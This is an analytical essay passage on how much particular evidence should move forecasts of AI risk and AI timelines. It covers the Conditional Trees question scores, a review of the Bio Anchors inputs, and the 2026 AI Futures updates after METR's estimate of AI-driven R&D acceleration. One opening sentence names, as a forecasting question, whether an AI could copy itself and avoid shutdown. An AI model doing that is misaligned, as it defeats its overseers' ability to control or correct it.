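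One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of participants were 22.7 points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. For at least half the people in each group, at least one question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. But the two groups mostly valued different questions, so research that narrows one group's uncertainty may do little to persuade the other. The concerned group's top questions tended to be about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

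The institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to reduce the disagreement much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That doesn't follow if they disagree about the answer to the question, as in the example of 33% and 8.5%. The essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* gives a different objection to comparing people this way, which is that people who disagree often see the problem in different terms, so a shared list of questions can miss what divides them.

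### Scoring a question

In a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. Their main score is the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average, measured by entropy:

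score = (entropy now − average entropy after the answer) / entropy now.

The score is the counterpart of the first-order index, but it uses entropy instead of variance. A score of 100% would mean that anyone who knew the answer would also know whether extinction happens.

The scores were low. The superforecasters' top question, with an average of 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without a response that noticeably reduced the risk of it happening again. The top question for 2030, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. Whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030 scored 1.7%. Popular questions from forecasting websites scored lower. For example, whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 scored 0.14%. Concerned experts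 gave that question 4.2%, and the question of whether the world would still lack a capable, aligned AI in 2070 14.7%.

A single person can dominate these averages. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, but at 10% if AI were preventing people from voting and so on by 2030, which they gave a 0.5% chance. These numbers give a score of 25%. Without this person, the question's average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. The choice of measure also matters, because under the same three probabilities, learning the answer to the question would remove only 5% of the variance.

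The scores for 2030 questions were also unstable. The superforecasters had rated most of the questions two months earlier, spending about a minute on each instead of twenty. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the quick scores and the later ones was 0.03. The person who scored the voting question at 25% had given it 1.8% in the quick round. For questions about 2050 and 2070, the overall correlation was 0.99, but it was only 0.1 to 0.4 for questions that scored below 1%. With so few people and such changeable answers, the ranking is weak evidence about which question is worth investigating. The general finding that scores were low is more believable, since most people in the study thought most of the questions would tell them little.

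### Checking that the answers fit together

A person's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition, should average to the unconditional forecast. McCaslin and colleagues checked part of this. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance, and a 30% chance of extinction if it happens, must put the overall chance of extinction at 12% or more, and the survey asked people to revise answers that broke this rule. But it didn't ask for the chance of extinction if the event *doesn't* happen. The scores use the value implied by the other answers, so any answers that pass the check automatically have the right average. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series based on the four most informative questions, uses conditional pairs, which ask about both cases and so allow a fuller test.

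Averaging across people can break the rule even when each person follows it. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, and a 50% chance of extinction if it happens. Another gives the event a 90% chance, and a 2% chance of extinction if it happens. Both give extinction no chance otherwise, so their overall forecasts are 5% and 1.8%, which average 3.4%. But their average chance for the event is 50%, and their average chance of extinction if it happens is 26%. Multiplying those averages gives 13%.

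In a later survey by McCaslin and colleagues, seven superforecasters gave a probability for each of the sixteen combinations of answers to four questions, and a chance of extinction given each combination. The group's overall chance of extinction came out at 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. McCaslin and colleagues note that two people had raised their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Those changes would bring the average to about 0.8% at most. The rest of the increase may come from the method, because McCaslin and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the combinations separately from the chances of extinction.

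Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, applied a stricter test to forecasts by 69 economists. On average, the economists gave a 38.6% chance to slow AI progress by 2030, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecast of yearly US economic growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. The average of these medians, weighted by the chance of each scenario, is 2.47%, close to the economists' unconditional median of 2.5%.

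The spreads are less consistent. Karger and colleagues asked for a range overall and a range under rapid progress, then calculated the range these implied for slow or moderate progress. For 11% to 21% of the economists, depending on the question and the date, the calculation gave a negative variance, which is impossible. This happens when someone gives rapid progress too high a probability and too wide a range for their overall range to be possible. For example, a 30% chance of a scenario with a standard deviation of 3 points contributes at least 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 to the total variance, so an overall standard deviation of 1.5 points, a variance of 2.25, is too small. Some of these cases may reflect the curves Karger and colleagues fitted to the answers rather than the economists' beliefs.

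After Karger and colleagues removed the impossible cases, the combined forecast of growth to 2030 had a standard deviation of 1.49 points. It would fall to 1.36 if the economists learned that progress had been slow or moderate, and rise to 1.98 if they learned that it had been rapid. The average remaining variance is therefore

0.86 × 1.36² + 0.14 × 1.98² = 2.14,

compared with 2.22 before. Learning whether AI progress was rapid would remove only about 4% of the variance. The combined forecast includes disagreement between economists as well as each one's own uncertainty, and Karger and colleagues find that the economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will arrive.

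## The Bio Anchors forecast after its inputs became known

The 2020 Bio Anchors report is one of the few AI timelines forecasts old enough to check input by input. Ajeya Cotra wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its median estimate was about 2050. By 2026, most published forecasts were earlier than that, and several of the growth rates Cotra had to guess had been recorded.

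### The inputs in 2020

One input is the requirement, the number of operations it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Nobody could measure it, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated it from six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
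| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does by age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
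| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains did over evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

For the three anchors with a brain-sized network,

requirement = operations per second × horizon length × number of data points.

The horizon length is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. In the medium-horizon case, multiplying about 10¹⁶ operations per second by a horizon of nine hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds) and about 10¹⁴ data points gives 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Cotra thought horizons from one second to several years were plausible, and called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty.

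The other inputs determine how soon developers can meet the requirement. Bio Anchors assumes that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years from 2025 on. It also assumes that spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. In the forecast, better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a total reduction of 3 orders of magnitude for the medium-horizon anchor. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the resulting forecast had a 10th percentile of 2031, a median of 2052 (which Cotra rounded to 2050), and a 90th percentile after 2100.

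### Where the spread came from

All of this spread came from the requirement, because the other inputs were fixed. The requirement therefore had a first-order index of 1, and hardware prices, spending and algorithms each had an index of zero. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), objected that treating core variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values made the model overconfident.

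The weights imply a wide distribution for the requirement. If we leave out "none of these" and rescale the other weights to total 100%, the six medians have a mean of 34.6 on the base-10 logarithmic scale and a variance of 11.9, or a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOMs. The full distribution has a larger standard deviation because each anchor also has a spread around its median. Much of the variation comes from horizon length. The medians of the three brain-sized networks, which differ only in their horizons, have a standard deviation of 2.6 OOMs.

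Inputs with an index of zero could still move the forecast a long way. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar kept Cotra's requirement but replaced the growth inputs with forecasts from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. This lowered the chance of affording transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to 20% and moved the median to about 2090, with spending growth making the most difference.

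### What had become known by 2026

Alexander compares Cotra's growth rates with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025. These figures combine data since 2020 with companies' plans for the next few years. Cotra was fairly close on spending and hardware prices but far off on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Alexander attributes to Cotra. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap. Part of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra's model left out.

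Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the component with the least research behind it. The estimate relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time, reasoning that researchers can improve more easily on a narrow, well-defined task than on whatever transformative AI requires. The unadjusted 16 months would have given algorithmic progress of about 68% a year and closed just under a third of the shortfall. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 model was an easy one.

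Cotra's estimate of training compute in 2025 was also close. It assumed spending of $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ operations in total. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-4, released in early 2023, it would reach 5 × 10²⁶ after two years. The assumptions about spending and price look less accurate separately, but their errors offset each other when multiplied. Hadshar reports that by 2023 computing was already cheaper than even Cotra's revised forecast for 2025, while the most expensive training run had cost less than a tenth of $1 billion.

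It is too early to call Cotra's spending forecast a success for the years after 2025. Cotra forecast that spending would double every two years, which is 1.41-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 1.32 for hardware prices and 1.3 for algorithms gives 2.4-fold annual growth in effective compute, well below Alexander's 3.6. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of total compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so spending on the largest single run may be growing more slowly, but it would have to be growing much more slowly to match Cotra's rate.

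### How far the corrections move the date

A rough version of the model shows the effect of each correction. It starts with 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 and calculates when effective compute will reach the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴, which is 7.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) higher. Algorithmic progress of 30% a year contributes 0.6 OOM between 2020 and 2025, leaving 7.3. Cotra's rates add 0.385 OOM a year, so the remainder takes 19 years.

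| Growth rates | Date without ceilings | Date with Cotra's ceilings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's | 2044 | 2045 |
| Physical compute corrected to 3.6-fold a year | 2036 | 2045 |
| Algorithms corrected to 3-fold a year | 2032 | 2044 |
| Both corrected | 2030 | 2044 |

Without ceilings, the table supports Alexander's view that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. With the ceilings, correcting the growth rates changes almost nothing, because faster growth only reaches the same limits sooner. Spending is capped at one percent of US output, or about $250 billion, so it can rise only 250-fold from $1 billion. Algorithmic progress, at threefold a year from 2020, reaches its ceiling of 3 orders of magnitude in 2026.

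Setting the growth rates and resolving them would therefore have given very different dates. A forecaster who only set the new rates in the model would have kept a date in the mid-2040s. One who learned that algorithms were improving threefold a year would also have doubted that this progress was about to stop, and so would have raised the ceiling on it. Correcting both rates but keeping the ceilings could even widen the forecast, because the short-horizon date, which assumes a ceiling of 2 OOMs for algorithms, moves from 2035 to 2029 while the medium-horizon date barely moves.

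Alexander also says that Crox recalculated the Full Takeoff Model, which built on Bio Anchors, and got a date of 2030. That date probably reflects more than growth rates, because in the update of the model described earlier, faster growth alone accounted for less than half of the shift.

### What knowing compute growth would have removed

Estimating what it was worth to know compute growth requires a distribution for each input, which the published model lacked. Take the margin by which effective compute exceeds the requirement in 2035:

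margin = constant + C + A − R,

where C is the growth of physical compute from 2025, A is the gain from algorithms since 2020 and R is the requirement, all in OOMs.

For C, the superforecasters' inputs imply 0.11 OOM a year, Cotra's imply 0.27, and the rate Alexander reports is 0.56. If a forecaster in 2020 had given an 80% interval from 0.11 to 0.56, the standard deviation would have been 0.45 / 2.56, or about 0.18 OOM a year, which makes 1.8 OOMs over ten years. The same method for algorithms, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.48, gives 2.2 OOMs over fifteen years. With 3.5 OOMs for the requirement and independent inputs,

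variance of the margin = 1.8² + 2.2² + 3.5² = 3.2 + 4.8 + 12.3 = 20.3.

| Learned | Share of variance removed | Fall in standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute growth | 16% | 8% |
| Algorithmic progress | 24% | 13% |
| Both | 40% | 22% |
| Requirement | 60% | 37% |

If compute and algorithms had the correlation of 0.39 estimated earlier from the work of Whitfill and colleagues, learning compute growth would have removed 30% of the variance and cut the standard deviation by 16%. These figures are probably too high, because the upper ends of the intervals were chosen with hindsight, the distribution for the requirement was wider than 3.5 OOMs, and a ceiling on spending would have limited how much C could vary.

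The forecast would have narrowed more in years, because growth turned out to be fast. Without ceilings, each OOM of uncertainty about the requirement adds 2.6 years to the spread of dates at Cotra's growth rates. It adds 1.5 years if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve as Cotra expected. This reduces the spread by 43%, but nobody could have counted on that in advance. If compute had grown as slowly as the superforecasters expected, each OOM would have added about 4.5 years, and the forecast would have widened.

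### Objections and replies

The most important input, the amount of training compute that transformative AI requires, is still unknown. Developers can rule out low values by exceeding them without producing transformative AI, and they have partly done so. Training runs reached five or six times 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Allowing for another year of growth and six years of threefold annual algorithmic progress gives roughly 10³⁰ operations in 2020 terms, a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, although some delay between training and effects is likely. Even dropping the lifetime anchor would reduce the standard deviation of the six medians only from 3.5 to 3.2 orders of magnitude.

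Alexander learns more from METR's time horizons, which are already longer than seconds, and he also doubts that transformative AI needs a horizon of years, so the plausible range is hours to weeks. He finds that keeping only the medium anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors cancel out. This holds for the central date, but the spread shrinks because using one anchor removes all the variance between anchors. METR's measure also differs from Cotra's horizon length. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon length concerns how a model gets feedback in training.

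The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method itself. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report did not make. So far the trends have mostly continued without a new paradigm, which supports the method. But Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines than Cotra's.

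Karnofsky's other defense was that the method should bound timelines. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful. Epoch AI supports this reading by arguing that training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when developers get there by any route. An early arrival would then not count against the report. But developers have largely followed the brute-force route, and the forecast now looks late because they progressed faster than the report's inputs allowed. The defense therefore covers the 2050 median but not the growth rates the report assumed.

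It is also hard to reconcile with how Cotra adjusted the result. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation, and too low for late ones. The model's probability for 2030 was only 8%, and a forecaster who made the same adjustment would have lowered it.

Forecasters mostly responded to the new evidence by changing methods, so there is no clean series of updates to study. Cotra moved to a median of 2040 in 2022. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project dropped the biological anchors. When someone changes the growth rates, the requirement and the model's structure together, we can't tell how much of the shift in their median came from any one input.

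The outcome is also still unknown. Saying that 2050 is twenty years too late only compares one forecast with newer ones, which could also be wrong. Compute and algorithms both grew faster than Cotra expected, as we would expect if the two are positively correlated, but two independent errors would also point in the same direction half the time.

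## The AI Futures forecasts of August and November 2026

Cotra's growth rates took years to check, but METR had estimated one of the quantities in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast by early November. The estimate was far above what the forecasters expected, and they had to decide how to use a model in which a value that high had almost no probability.

### A forecast from three inputs

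In August, Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

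Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20x. With these values, the part of the uplift above 1x has to grow 19-fold. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

Even present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study from February 2026 found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x. From the amount of code Anthropic was producing, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that AI had more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

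The formula subtracts 1 from uplift, so small differences matter a lot when uplift is low. Going from 1.04x to 1.2x multiplies the part above 1 by five and saves almost 12 months. Raising the final uplift from 20x to 32x, the median in the full AI Futures Model, adds only 3.5 months.

Suppose the forecaster learns that present uplift is 4x. If the doubling time stays at 5 months, the answer falls from 21 months to 13. But a higher uplift today also suggests that uplift has been growing faster. If uplift was 1.25x seven months ago, the part above 1 has grown from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings at about 2 months each, and at that rate the answer falls to about 5 months.

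| Present uplift | Months left, doubling time held at 5 months | Doubling time if uplift was 1.25x seven months ago | Months left with that doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5x | 26 | 7.0 months | 37 |
| 2x | 21 | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 3x | 16 | 2.3 months | 8 |
| 4x | 13 | 2.0 months | 5 |

Over this range, setting present uplift moves the answer by 13 months, and resolving it moves the answer by 32 months. A forecaster who draws present uplift and the doubling time independently therefore gets too narrow a range of dates and underestimates how much a good measurement of present uplift would narrow that range.

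The past value of 1.25x is only illustrative. It is the median from a survey of Anthropic employees chosen for their heavy use of the company's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey. The AI Futures Project also noted that the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. With a present uplift of 4x, that gives 9 months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

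Employees probably overestimate their uplift, but that need not affect the doubling time. If they reported three times their true gain above 1x in both surveys, the true values were 1.08x and 2x, and the doubling time is still about 2 months. Correcting the bias moves the forecast only from 5 months to 8. If they exaggerated only in the later survey, the true values were 1.25x and 2x, and the correction moves the forecast to 15 months. A forecaster who gets a better measurement of present uplift therefore also needs to know why the old one was wrong.

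### The August percentiles

The full model adds several effects that the formula leaves out, such as a doubling time that shortens as full automation approaches. After adjusting its output by judgment, the three forecasters gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 10th to 90th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
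| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

The three medians are within 26 months of one another, but Lifland's 80% interval is thirteen times as wide as Kokotajlo's. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so the chance that governments slow it down doesn't widen any of the intervals.

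Some of the width comes from doubts about the model. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also allowed for unknown mistakes, and was glad to have done the same with the AI 2027 model. That model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, which Lifland thought looked more accurate by August 2026. Kokotajlo instead made the forecast slightly narrower than the model's output.

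Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models were keeping up a fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, to cut the horizon an automated coder needs from 3 years to 1. Evidence from the same few models moved two inputs in the same direction. A Monte Carlo run that draws the two inputs independently leaves out this link.

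### What three agreeing methods are worth

Kokotajlo narrowed the forecast because three methods gave nearly the same date. One extrapolates time horizons, and another extrapolates coding uplift. The third uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much revenue such a company would have when it had just reached the milestone. Kokotajlo chose the inputs without working out the dates they implied, so he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

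How much reason depends on whether the methods share their errors. If three estimates each have standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average has variance

σ² × (1 + 2r) / 3.

Averaging cuts the standard deviation by 42% if the errors are independent, by 18% if their correlation is 0.5, and by only 7% if it is 0.8.

The three dates seem likely to be highly correlated. Each method only sets how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The same model then projects how fast effective compute will grow, so a mistake in that projection moves all three dates together. The same person also chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing inputs for the uplift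 method.

Close agreement is a sign of shared errors. Suppose each method is uncertain by 12 months. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between two methods (its standard deviation) is 17 months. With a correlation of 0.8, it is under 8 months. With normal errors, almost exact agreement among all three methods is five times as likely at a correlation of 0.8 as with independent errors. Agreement could also mean that the methods are more accurate than the forecaster thought, which would justify Kokotajlo's conclusion, since halving every error makes such agreement four times as likely. The dates alone can't separate these explanations, because the differences between them reflect only the errors the methods don't share.

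The AI Futures Project combined the methods in a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift, rather than averaging the dates. To draw from a mixture, the computer picks one method at random according to the weights, then draws a date from that method's distribution. If three methods have the same mean and each has a standard deviation of 12 months, the mixture also has a standard deviation of 12 months, so their agreement does not narrow the forecast. If their means are instead spaced 6 months apart and their weights are equal, the mixture's standard deviation rises to 13 months.

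Averaging makes sense if each method is a noisy measurement of the same date, and a mixture makes sense if one method is right but nobody knows which. Learning which method is right would, on average, leave a mixture's variance unchanged if the methods' means agree and reduce it by 14% if the means are 6 months apart. The extra confidence in Kokotajlo's forecast therefore came from his judgment, not from how the model combined the methods.

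### METR's estimate

The new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their published report centers on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

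Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest of Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump instead of a faster trend.

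METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a pace of 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7 times the historical one, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. The 1.7 is much less certain than it looks. If the total is 1.4, the same 80% share gives 1.3. If AI accounts for only half of the extra 0.9, the result is 1.45. METR would not have been surprised by a total anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and an 80% share of that acceleration gives 1.24 to 2.6.

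METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that something other than AI contributed to it in late 2025. In August, Halstead had mentioned a rumored "pretraining overhang", a backlog of possible improvements that could lift progress above trend in 2026. The model did not account for it precisely. The more such a backlog contributed to the acceleration, the smaller AI's share must be.

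Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays the AI Futures Project's caution that a published curve supports the 1.9, while the public evidence for the 80%, and so for the 1.7, is much thinner.

Saying that overall progress is 1.7 times as fast is also a much stronger claim than saying that employees are 1.7 times as productive. Suppose training compute contributes 0.7 OOM a year and algorithms 1.0, as in Epoch AI's figures. If training compute grows no faster, algorithms have to improve 2.2 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. Because researchers also need compute for experiments, staff productivity would have to rise by more than that. With the exponent of 0.67 for staff that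 Whitfill and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, and no increase in experiment compute, AI would have to make the staff about 3.2 times as productive. METR's estimate is therefore also relevant to the uplift figures in the August forecast.

### Filtering the runs

Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts by keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7x speed-up. Even under Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would have reached it.

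They then looked at when the surviving runs reached a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The median was February 2027, only a month after the 10th percentile Kokotajlo and Halstead had given in August for the automated coder, an easier milestone.

The remaining runs share unusual values of other inputs. In the median remaining run, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and further automation keeps speeding up progress after that.

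Lifland and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 as well as 1.7x in November, and it gave later dates. Under this filter, the part of the speed-up above 1 has to grow from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. The looser filter also lets through faster-growing runs, such as one that goes from 1.1x to 1.7x over the same period and doubles that part every 2.1 months. As in the three-input model, an earlier data point fixes the growth rate, but here it makes the forecast later.

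The May value deserves as much scrutiny as the November one. If the speed-up had already been 1.4x in May, the doubling time would be 7.4 months, which would push the dates back much further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to 凤凰网, METR thought Anthropic had understated how fast AI was speeding up its research at the time. A higher speed-up in summer is alarming in itself, but it means slower growth if the November value stays the same.

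The November update also includes simpler methods, which give a wider range of dates than the three methods did in August:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November value only | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
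| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating self-reported staff uplift | Mid-2028 |

The forecasters' treatment of uncertainty in the parameters changes the date from July to September, and trusting the self-reported uplift figures changes it from July to December. Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in those data, or slower progress at other companies, would affect several of them at once.

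### How far the published ranges moved

The August percentiles above are for the automated coder, while November's headline figures are chances that later milestones arrive by a given date. The two sets of figures still allow a partial comparison for the superhuman AI researcher. Such an AI must also be able to do all of a company's coding, so it can't arrive before the automated coder. This means that Lifland's August median for it was January 2030 or later, and Halstead's was January 2029 or later. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

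In November, all the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. This moved Lifland's median at least two years earlier, and Halstead's and Kokotajlo's about a year or more. The early half of Lifland's distribution also narrowed, from at least 41 months in August (the date of the forecast to January 2030) to less than 14 in November. A median in 2027 doesn't limit the later half, which could still span decades if Lifland kept a large allowance for mistakes in the model.

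On some questions the forecasters probably became less certain. Suppose Lifland had given a 10% chance in August that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027, and gave 60% in November. The variance of this yes-or-no question would have risen from 0.09 to 0.24. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and at those odds the variance of a yes-or-no question is at least 91% of its maximum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. That is closer to the AI Futures Project's view than the alarm over the update might suggest.

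### Whether the surprise discredits the model

A forecaster who fully trusted the August model should mainly have doubted METR's report. Suppose the model gave the November speed-up a normal distribution with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so that 1.7 or more had a 2% chance. If the range from 1.24 to 2.6 is roughly a 90% interval, the error in METR's figure of 1.7 has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Weighting the model's forecast and METR's figure by their precision gives an updated mean of 1.38, a fifth of the way from 1.3 to 1.7.

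Keeping only runs near 1.7x gives METR's figure almost full weight. That is reasonable if the forecaster thinks the model's distribution was too narrow, but in that case the model's runs are a doubtful guide to what happens next. Mowshowitz questions whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. Much of the evidence was available before METR's report, including an estimate of at least 1.5x in an Anthropic model's documentation six weeks earlier.

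An improbable result counts against a model only if some alternative made it more probable. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in the model, and thought that if it was wrong, a speed-up of 1.7x or more had a 20% chance. Using 4% for the model and treating the speed-up as established, confidence in the model falls to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%.

The forecast should then mix the filtered runs with the alternative. If, to take invented numbers, the filtered runs put the milestone 4 months away with a standard deviation of 3 months, and the alternative puts it 20 months away with a standard deviation of 12, the mixture has a standard deviation of 12 months, compared with 3 for the filtered runs alone. The filtered distribution will be too narrow for any forecaster who thinks the model has a real chance of being wrong.

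Lifland and colleagues considered whether badly chosen parameters or flaws in the modeling caused the model's error. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations is that nearly complete automation of coding speeds up research more than the model assumed. If so, a 1.7x speed-up doesn't require AI with as much research taste as in the filtered runs, and a superhuman AI researcher could be further off than February 2027.

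Even when a model's structure is right, filtering can adjust the wrong parameters. Suppose the speed-up is the sum of two independent normal inputs with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. If the speed-up is 0.4 higher than expected, filtering raises the estimate of the first input by 0.32 and of the second by 0.08, in proportion to their variances. But if the forecast was off because the forecaster was overconfident about the second input, most of the correction would go to the first. The filtered runs would then forecast badly even though they matched November's speed-up exactly.

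Forecasters can test for this by checking other quantities, such as research taste, in the runs that survive. In August, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. That fits the surviving runs, but it isn't an independent test, because Lifland and Halstead had already used P-Zero's work to choose their August inputs.

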